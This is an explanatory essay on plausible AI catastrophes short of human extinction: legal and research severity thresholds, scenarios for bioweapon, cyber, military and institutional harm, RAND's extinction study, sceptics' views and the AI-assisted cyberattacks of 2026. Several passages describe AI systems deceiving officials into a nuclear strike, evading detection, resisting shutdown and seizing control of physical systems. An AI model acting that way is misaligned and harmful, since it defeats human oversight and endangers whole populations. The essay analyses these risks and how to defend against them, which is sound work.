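# AI catastrophe short of human extinction: how plausible it is, and whether a non-zero probability is reason enough to act

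## What counts as great harm short of extinction, and what is in dispute

An AI catastrophe short of extinction is harm from artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic loss or the collapse of major institutions. Experts usually describe two broad routes to it, according to the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). People might use a powerful system as a weapon, for example by getting its help with a biological agent, or they might lose control of a system that then attacks infrastructure.

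Public debate has mostly concerned the bigger claim that AI could kill everyone. In May 2023, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The comparison is odd because pandemics have killed tens of millions of people without causing human extinction, and a nuclear war might well do the same.

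Human extinction returned to the headlines in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned publicly and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Such resignations had happened before. This time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, senior people still at the company agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern is greater among more senior employees, and that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them.

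Axios reported this as an admission of a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity, which is a weak paraphrase of Hubinger. "Non-zero" could mean one in ten or one in ten billion, and how to respond depends a good deal on which it is. "Doom" is also vague. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which is a different event from the one Hubinger had in mind. Hinton has offered 10% to 20% and also told CNN that people who produce such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

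### A ladder of severity

Lawmakers have set the lowest threshold for great harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident and involve a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

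New York first chose a slightly higher figure. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's thresholds and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical.

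Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes two thousand unrelated frauds of $1 million each, as well as a slow loss of jobs or of trust in elections.

Researchers use a much higher threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 participants distributed probabilities across five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. The top level, "catastrophic", began at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or harm to institutions on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in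 the scale, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and too small for "catastrophic".

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and practised forecasters estimated long-range dangers, used an even higher threshold. Ezra Karger, its lead author, said in an interview (80,000 Hours, *#200*) that the organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, within five years.

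| Threshold | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident, with a frontier model involved |
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | Within five years; grave harm to institutions also qualifies |
| 2022 tournament | At least 10% of humanity dead, about 800 million | No financial bar | Deaths within a five-year period |

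The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher than the laws', and the tournament's is 800 times higher than the Delphi study's. Two people can therefore give very different odds of an "AI catastrophe" without disagreeing about AI. Saeri and colleagues point to their lower threshold when they compare their panel's answers, above 10% for most risks, with tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

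Deaths and financial losses placed at the same level of severity can also differ in value. If a life is valued at $10 million, a round figure of roughly the size US regulators use when they weigh safety rules, one million deaths come to $10 trillion. That is a hundred times the $100 billion the Delphi study places at the same level. The thresholds in the laws are much closer, since 50 deaths come to $500 million and the property damage threshold is $1 billion.

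An expert on the panel who gave a 15% chance of catastrophic harm from some risk may therefore have pictured a mass killing, or a financial loss in which nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the harms used as anchors may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. It is safest to read such a percentage as the chance of harm that meets at least the lowest of the thresholds.

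### Extinction, existential catastrophe and recoverable catastrophe

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Forecasters relax this definition slightly for practical purposes, and the 2022 tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential risk is the broader chance of either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the difficulty with this definition comes from the second part.

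Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide great harm short of extinction into two kinds. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never again build a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, though they might be alive and even prosperous. This could happen without a disaster, if people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer reverse the arrangement.

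The definition depends on what "permanent" means, which is hard to say. The philosopher Hilary Greaves starts from extinction in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and later considers whether a more purely descriptive definition is possible. Forecasters need one so that someone can tell whether the event happened. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the forecasting researcher Jhrosenberg reports that one project settled on calling a collapse "unrecoverable" if world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million consecutive years. A plague that killed four billion people and took five centuries to recover from would fall far outside that definition.

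Such a plague would be a recoverable catastrophe, and so would everything smaller on the ladder. For Sienicki and Sienicki, a catastrophe is recoverable if humans survive, enough of civilisation's capacity remains or can be rebuilt, and people keep or can regain control of their affairs.

Their account also explains why a person can doubt extinction and still take the lesser harms seriously. For the routes that run through a disaster, they describe a chain of five steps: an AI-related hazard has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and survival or recovery then fails. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last is especially hard to establish because people live across the planet in very different circumstances and some would probably adapt. Rejecting that step gives no reason to reject the earlier ones, which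 include the civilisation-scale catastrophe.

Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI and cybersecurity, argued in ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that existential risk gets more attention than its likelihood deserves. In Das's view, shortages of chips and good data limit how far an AI system could improve itself and escape human control. Das nonetheless accepted a "more plausible" path to wide-scale destruction, in which a malevolent person asks an AI system how to make a biological agent and then releases it. A shortage of chips for future models would not stop someone from using an existing one.

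Some doubts about extinction also apply to lesser catastrophes. If AI systems give no practical help to someone trying to make a weapon, that route leads neither to a million deaths nor to extinction. It therefore matters which step of the argument a sceptic doubts. Someone can also believe in extinction risk without believing in the risk of lesser catastrophe, for example by holding that an AI system far beyond human abilities would either kill everyone or harm no one, with little in between.

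### Probability, expected loss and deep uncertainty

A figure like Hubinger's is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something, whether or not frequencies support it. So are the Delphi percentages, which Saeri and colleagues describe as summaries of expert belief. An actuary with the death records of a million 60-year-olds can say quite accurately what share of next year's 60-year-olds will die, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

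Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 1 million people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives. A hazard certain to kill 1,000 people has the same expected loss, though a health service could plan for that hazard and might be overwhelmed by the attack. Rare outcomes with very large consequences are called tail risks, and they can account for most of the total expected loss. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of 1 million deaths and another gives a 0.1% chance of 800 million, the second forecast has a much lower probability but a higher expected loss, 800,000 lives compared with 100,000.

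This arithmetic needs a probability, and sometimes no good one exists. Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from deep uncertainty (also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight), where people can name the outcomes but cannot give them well-founded probabilities. A casino with a roulette wheel faces risk, because it knows the odds of every number even though it cannot predict the next spin. An insurer faces deep uncertainty when it considers covering damage from a kind of AI system nobody has built yet. It can list possible outcomes, such as no claim, a large claim or a claim that bankrupts it, but no actuarial table gives their probabilities.

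Only some AI dangers, such as cybercrime, have a track record that can partly anchor an estimate of how likely they are. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and about extreme concentrations of power, which have no past cases to count.

### Two questions, and four things "concern" can mean

Arguments about AI catastrophe tend to mix two disputes. The first is a factual one about whether harm on this scale is plausible, given what AI systems can do and what would have to go wrong. The second is about whether a probability above zero is enough to justify concern, if that is all anyone can establish. A person might find a million deaths quite plausible and still oppose every proposed restriction as useless, or find the scenario far-fetched and still want safeguards because they cost so little.

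The second question has no single answer, because "concern" can mean at least four things. The mildest is attention, meaning that someone competent monitors the problem. That costs a few salaries, and a small probability is enough to justify it. A non-zero probability alone is not quite enough, because countless imaginable harms have one and nobody can monitor them all.

Concern can also mean funding research, and deep uncertainty counts in favour of this spending because better evidence is what is missing. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The paper presents SB 53 largely as a way out of this dilemma, because the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy.

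The size of the probability matters most in choosing between the third and fourth meanings, cheap safeguards and costly restrictions. For example, a safeguard that costs $10 million and would entirely prevent a $100 billion loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 10,000. A restriction that costs $50 billion and would prevent the same loss is worth it only if the probability is above 1 in 2.

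People made both kinds of demand in 2026. Nolan reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Building such tools is a fairly small commitment compared with using them. By mid-September, Amodei and other industry leaders were making statements that ABC11 described as calls for an actual slowdown.

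How probable a harm must be to justify a slowdown depends on how severe the harm is and how well the slowdown works. If the $50 billion restriction only halved the chance of the $100 billion loss, it would break even only if the loss were otherwise certain. If it fully prevented 1 million deaths, valued at $10 million each, it would break even if the chance of those deaths were otherwise 1 in 200.

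## Scenario analysis: how AI could cause mass harm without ending humanity

Analysts often begin with scenarios because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. They write down the steps that would lead from an AI system to mass harm, then ask which of those steps could fail. Safety engineers study chemical plants in much the same way, working out what would have to leak, which valve would have to stick and who would have to miss the alarm.

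*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the path to catastrophe into a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, an event, which is a change in circumstances that releases the harm, and a consequence, which is the result. For example, the hazard is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The model counts as a hazard even if it never hurts anyone, and the same abilities are also useful for medical research.

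Defences can be upstream, such as removing a dangerous ability from a model to reduce the hazard, or downstream, such as stockpiling vaccines to limit the harm once something has gone wrong.

### A biological attack

For AI to contribute to a deliberate pandemic, someone has to want mass death or accept the risk of it. An AI system has to give that person help beyond what textbooks and search engines offer. The person then needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and has to produce and release an agent that works and spreads. Finally, health authorities have to fail to contain the outbreak while it is small.

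The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst outcomes of advanced AI, singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks among near-term misuses because both draw on software abilities, can do great damage and are becoming easier to acquire.

AI matters most at the step where the attacker needs help. Chin distinguishes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from biological design tools, which are specialised models for scientific work. Chin sees a clearer danger in combining the two than in chatbots alone. In 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that an AI model had suggested a previously unknown path to a biological weapon. The concern was uplift, meaning that AI would make known steps easier or open them to more people. Experiments are needed to measure how much easier AI makes these steps.

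Whoever posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001 had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment, but killed only five people. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and an attack that killed about a million people would probably need an agent that does. Each infection would then give doctors another chance to notice the outbreak.

Sienicki and Sienicki place defences at every stage, from limits on access to models, through laboratory practice and screening, to the public health response. The earlier defences are hard to design because harmless and harmful research can look alike. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The company acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines.

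RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts on what might happen if those defences failed (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Because the escape is accidental, the chain no longer requires anyone to intend a pandemic.

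The participants disagreed on whether AI merely multiplies existing biological threats or changes their nature, and on whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on particular groups that might misuse them. Their advice depended on how they judged these questions. They ranked biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. It works whether or not AI helped to make the virus, so a government can support it without first deciding how dangerous AI is. However, the exercises assumed the virus existed, so they provide no evidence that anyone could make one.

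### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and Chin notes that it can take place entirely in the digital world and that AI agents could, in theory, carry it out without human involvement. The path to mass harm is less direct, though, because the damage depends on the target. Stealing customer records causes financial losses, but to kill many people, an attack has to cut off something they need to stay alive, such as clean water or power in winter, for longer than they can cope without it.

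This chain of events therefore requires an attacker with a capable model, a weakness in critical systems, widespread failures, and operators who cannot restore service in time. According to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could within months be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of machines linked by malicious software. In that scenario, damage could reach billions of dollars and affect power grids, water and transport. A $5 billion loss would be five times the threshold in California's law and one-twentieth of the threshold in the Delphi study.

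Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways damage could become much wider. In a common-mode failure, many services share a weakness and fail under the same conditions, as when hundreds of water companies run the same faulty software. In propagation, one failure causes another. A power cut might disable the phone network, which would slow the repair crews and prolong the power cut. They cite modelling from 2010 in which linked networks proved more fragile than the same networks considered separately, but caution that applying this result to real infrastructure requires evidence about how real services depend on one another.

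Defenders can break this chain by finding and fixing weaknesses first, and AI helps them do that as well. They can also keep manual controls, spare equipment and separate means of communication to limit the harm if an attack succeeds. But if automated attacks and responses interact faster than people can follow, operators may have to act before they understand what is happening.

### Military escalation

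In the military scenario, AI contributes to a war without having the goal of starting one. Two hostile states use AI in their warning systems, planning or weapons. An error or a deception makes an attack seem to be under way or imminent. Leaders have too little time to check, or trust the system too much to try, so they order a strike, and the other side retaliates.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke focus on two ways military AI could cause a global catastrophe. One is the use of swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, which they weigh against the barriers and disincentives to building them. The other is the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems, and they identify six ways this could make escalation more likely.

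In a 2025 study, RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because command and control systems have strict safeguards, ABC News reports. They considered three ways this might change, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain. An AI system might gain unauthorised control when safeguards were weak. Or it might deceive the people in charge, with messages that persuade them a strike is necessary or with falsified technical data.

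If an AI system deceives people into launching nuclear weapons, a human still gives the order, so a rule that only people may launch them would not prevent every version of this scenario. Those making the decision also need information from sources the AI system cannot alter, and enough time to compare those sources.

Chin's scenario starts earlier, with a race between countries to develop AI. The race raises tension until a minor event, which need not involve AI, sets off a war. Most of the defences against this are diplomatic. A perfectly reliable AI model would not remove the danger and might intensify the race.

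### Eroded institutions and concentrated power

AI might harm institutions without any single disastrous event. In Chin's scenario, AI systems become good at most kinds of work, organisations adopt them because they are useful, and people lose the jobs that gave them an income and some influence over events. This is hard to prevent at the source because people want the systems that cause it. Chin focuses instead on limiting the damage, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

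A small group could also deliberately use AI to gain power, through surveillance, prediction and persuasion. A ruler who once needed thousands of informers might need far fewer. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing power has become concentrated is not enough to predict catastrophe. Anyone making that prediction also has to explain how the group's influence would become harmful and why the usual means of correction, such as courts and elections, would fail. They also don't assume that powerful AI is safe if it is widely distributed, since it may then be harder to monitor.

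A useful test for both versions is whether people could still reverse the arrangement in practice. For example, a hospital may keep the legal right to turn off an AI system but be unable to manage without it, because the last employee who knew how has retired.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) defines the gradual route more precisely by contrasting two hypotheses. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an AI system far more intelligent than people causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this view when he describes existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". On the "accumulative" hypothesis, a long series of less severe disruptions wears down society's resilience until a further shock triggers the collapse.

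Kasirzadeh has familiar disruptions in mind, including unaccountable systems, biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic or environmental instability. Each might be tolerable alone, just as no single emission of greenhouse gas changes the climate. On this account, people who worry about present harms from AI and people who worry about existential risk may be looking at different stages of the same process, though they often regard each other as rivals.

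Kasirzadeh writes about collapse without recovery, but the same mechanism could also cause lesser catastrophes. A society with weakened institutions might handle a pandemic or a banking crisis far worse than it once would have, suffer enormous losses and then rebuild.

The hypothesis is difficult to test. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so it is hard to tell whether a given year of outages and scandals has brought society closer to it. Small disruptions can also make a society stronger if they prompt people to repair what failed. And if the final shock were a war or a drought, observers might never agree on how much of the collapse AI caused.

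### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND's 2025 study covered more than the nuclear question. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed it, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They counted only the death of everyone, not the collapse of society. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try.

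They examined three routes, starting with nuclear war. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team thought the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Disease came closer to threatening extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly total lethality. The main obstacle was that the AI system would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. The researchers could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

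The third route was deliberately heating the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it found no clear role for AI.

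The original hypothesis therefore did not fully hold, but the team found that each route to extinction was extremely demanding. An AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and avoid detection, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. The last is a serious obstacle because the people who run power stations and data centres would be dying too. Vermeer thinks that somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

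Those obstacles offer much less protection against a catastrophe that leaves survivors. A million deaths, the Delphi study's threshold, would be about 1 in 8,000 people now alive. An attack or accident on that scale does not have to reach isolated communities, and it can be over within weeks.

| Needed for extinction, according to RAND | Needed for a catastrophe with survivors |
|---|---|
| The AI system has the objective of killing everyone | A person intends harm, or nobody does and the harm is an accident |
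| The AI system controls key physical systems | It influences one important system, or helps a person who can cause the harm |
| It persuades people to help and escapes detection until the end | An attacker avoids detection until the attack; an accident needs no concealment |
| It keeps operating without human maintainers | It can stop working as soon as the damage is done |

The RAND team ruled out human extinction through nuclear war, but Vermeer calls the war it imagined "cataclysmic", so the study is not general reassurance about AI.

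One convincing scenario would show that AI could cause extinction, but three unconvincing ones cannot rule it out, because a very capable AI system might use a method the team never considered. The routes might also work together. The team recognised that a disease would not need to be as lethal if a nuclear attack on the survivors followed, and that a much smaller human population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

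### What makes a disaster permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that recovery from a catastrophe depends less on the number of deaths than on what remains, including people, knowledge, infrastructure, institutions and the ability to coordinate. Two disasters with equal losses could therefore lead to very different futures. A country might still have generators, engineers and fuel, but no working communications or accepted authority to bring them together.

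A slow recovery does not show that the loss is permanent, because rebuilding may still be possible.

The paper gives this distinction a simple mathematical form. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* the probability of avoiding every permanent outcome if *C* occurs. The total probability of a permanent outcome is then:

P(permanent outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without *C*)

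The final term covers cases such as a gradual and peaceful loss of human control. The paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the calculation. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and *Q* is 98%, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent outcome is 0.1%, and the chance of a recoverable one is 4.9%, or 49 times as high.

Under this formula, *Q*, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, can fall even when the world becomes safer. Suppose that better defences halve the chance of catastrophe to 2.5% by preventing only recoverable catastrophes. The chance of a permanent outcome is still 0.1%, but permanent outcomes now make up 4% of catastrophes instead of 2%, so *Q* falls from 98% to 96%.

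According to the paper, an AI system that pursues the wrong goals would cause a permanent loss only if its training, its evaluation, limits on what it can do, governance, emergency intervention and finally recovery all proved inadequate. Misuse can bypass the first barrier, training, because a system that helps an attacker may be doing what its user asked.

One way to intervene is to turn the model off, which works best early. Doing so can stop the model from giving further help or commands, but it cannot undo the release of a virus. It may also be hard to do if a bank or hospital cannot operate without the model.

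### What sceptics get right

In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction. Species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment, and in their view none of these applies to current AI. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligent one would presumably understand that killing its suppliers would be self-defeating.

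For that dependence to end, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chip manufacturing and power station construction. This would take a long time, and people would see it happening. The essay calls such developments "natural checkpoints" when people could step in.

The same authors accept that "massive death" from the misuse of AI is "a real possibility". They also think accidents could kill many people, potentially millions, for example if a government put AI into an autonomous nuclear strike system. They believe a flawed and rather unintelligent system is more likely to cause such an accident than a superintelligent one.

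These views are consistent because the arguments against extinction do not apply to misuse. A terrorist does not need an automated economy, and the AI system's dependence on human suppliers would not restrain a person who wanted to kill. A small group might also prepare an attack unnoticed, whereas a country cannot automate its mines and power stations in secret, which gives people a chance to intervene. Governments could build autonomous weapons in secret too, although the essay treats that as another point at which people could intervene.

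The essay's practical objection is that attention is limited. Politicians can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many dangers, so time spent on rogue superintelligence may be taken from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. This is a reason to give lesser catastrophes more attention, since several of the harms the essay lists could contribute to such a catastrophe.

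Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher and member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the worst-case scenarios "sci-fi" and suggested that they help AI companies recruit a certain kind of employee, according to ABC News. That possible benefit is a fair reason to treat a company's warnings about its own products with some suspicion, although a self-interested warning can still be true. It is a weaker reason to doubt RAND, which does not sell AI models.

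A different objection is that institutions adapt, so people may learn to manage AI too. Sienicki and Sienicki take this objection seriously and point out that aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear energy all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. Vermeer makes the related point that societies have carried on after terrible plagues.

The strength of the objection depends on what "absorbing" a shock means. If it means that society survives and rebuilds, the objection is a good argument against permanent collapse but almost no argument against catastrophe, because a country that recovered from an attack with a million deaths would still have suffered a catastrophe. If it means that doctors, engineers and officials would stop the harm while it was small, the objection does bear on catastrophe, but it has to hold for each chain of events separately. Success with aircraft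 safety shows that institutions can learn, but not that they would detect an engineered virus in time.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them. Whether that is happening is a factual question, and the answer may differ between chains. Water companies could fit manual controls within a few years, but restoring trust in a court system might take a generation.

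### How much a scenario can prove

A coherent scenario shows that an outcome is possible, or at least that nobody has found a contradiction in it, but not that the outcome is likely. Chin acknowledges that each chain in that paper is one example of how a risk might develop, and assigns no probabilities to them.

Adding detail to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because each detail is another thing that has to be true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 3%. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "A cyberattack causes a long blackout" is more probable than "a criminal group uses an AI agent to cause a long blackout in January", though the longer version is easier to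 picture.

Warnings about AI sound empty without a scenario, but any particular scenario is probably wrong. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

The same arithmetic can mislead sceptics. The chance of catastrophe covers every route to it, including routes nobody has described, so refuting one scenario does not rule out the others. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 1% chance each add up to 10%, so a critic could show that each route is improbable without showing that catastrophe is improbable.

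Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the risk of disaster if one cause defeats several defences. Suppose a power station has two safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail together 1 time in 10,000. If both depend on the same network connection and fail only when it does, they fail together 1 time in 100. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against counting layers of protection without checking what they share.

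Scenarios become stronger evidence when someone measures their individual steps. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating, for example, how often operators detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still act, and how often their intervention succeeds. Such measurements would replace some of the guesses in a scenario. However, results from today's systems may not hold for more capable ones, and a town's recovery from a local blackout is weak evidence of how a continent would cope with a much larger one.

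## The record so far: AI incidents and comparable past disasters

By early December 2026, no known event caused by AI had killed a million people or led to a $100 billion loss, the thresholds in the Delphi study. AI had contributed to many smaller harms, mostly cyberattacks, and these increased sharply in the last months of the year.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For some months, officials warned of a wave of cyberattacks that they had not yet observed. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that AI would transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that there was no comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen one by 3 November, according to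 *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The increase had therefore begun while officials were still reporting none. Victims often take weeks to discover and report an intrusion, so a month may have had more attacks than were known at the time.

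The attackers used software, designed for authorised security tests, that lets an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker gave only rudimentary instructions and the AI agent broke in after 90 minutes. The NCSC found that the effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems. It also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind.

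Japan has the most detailed figures, because companies there must report leaks of personal data within days. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with three to four in the previous fiscal year. Companies had reported the loss of 260 million personal records since April, more than twice the population of Japan, so many people must appear more than once.

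Nippon.com's staff wrote that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI, not that AI had been confirmed in each case. One attack on a shared supplier can also affect many companies. On 13 November, hackers breached a single Japanese information service and exposed data from about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each affected company files its own report, the number of reports can grow much faster than the number of attacks.

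The FBI described a similar pattern in an alert, republished by JC Post as *FBI warning* (2026), about Artex, an open-source tool that criminals had used since at least August. In one campaign, criminals used it to take the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Artex's developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it, and the copies remained in use.

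On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The title of the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) sounds more alarming than it should because a presidential order requires the bureau to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name the agencies that hackers had targeted.

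Most published figures are for the number of records, companies or people affected, and few are for financial losses, so the attacks are hard to place on the ladder of severity. The Japanese leaks would amount to a $100 billion loss only if the 260 million records cost somebody an average of about $385 each. Attacks on infrastructure sectors could in principle do more damage, but stealing data from a power company is very different from cutting off the power.

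### The PHP alarm

On 21 October 2026, the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found using OpenAI and Google models. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and security specialists feared that the flaws would let attackers into a large part of the web at once. Word of the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, had leaked before the release, and many people expected attackers with AI to exploit the flaws before the owners of millions of websites installed the fixes.

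*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempted attacks began on 17 October, four days before the fixes. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had succeeded, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts.

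Some attacks later succeeded. By 26 October, hackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. The hackers, whom Corvin links to China, had also breached a network with ties to the US government. These breaches were serious for the victims but very different from the collapse people had feared.

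The response also caused disruption. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, reports that Japanese banks went offline and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. Johnson reports that some later outages in the United States also appear to have come partly from the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found.

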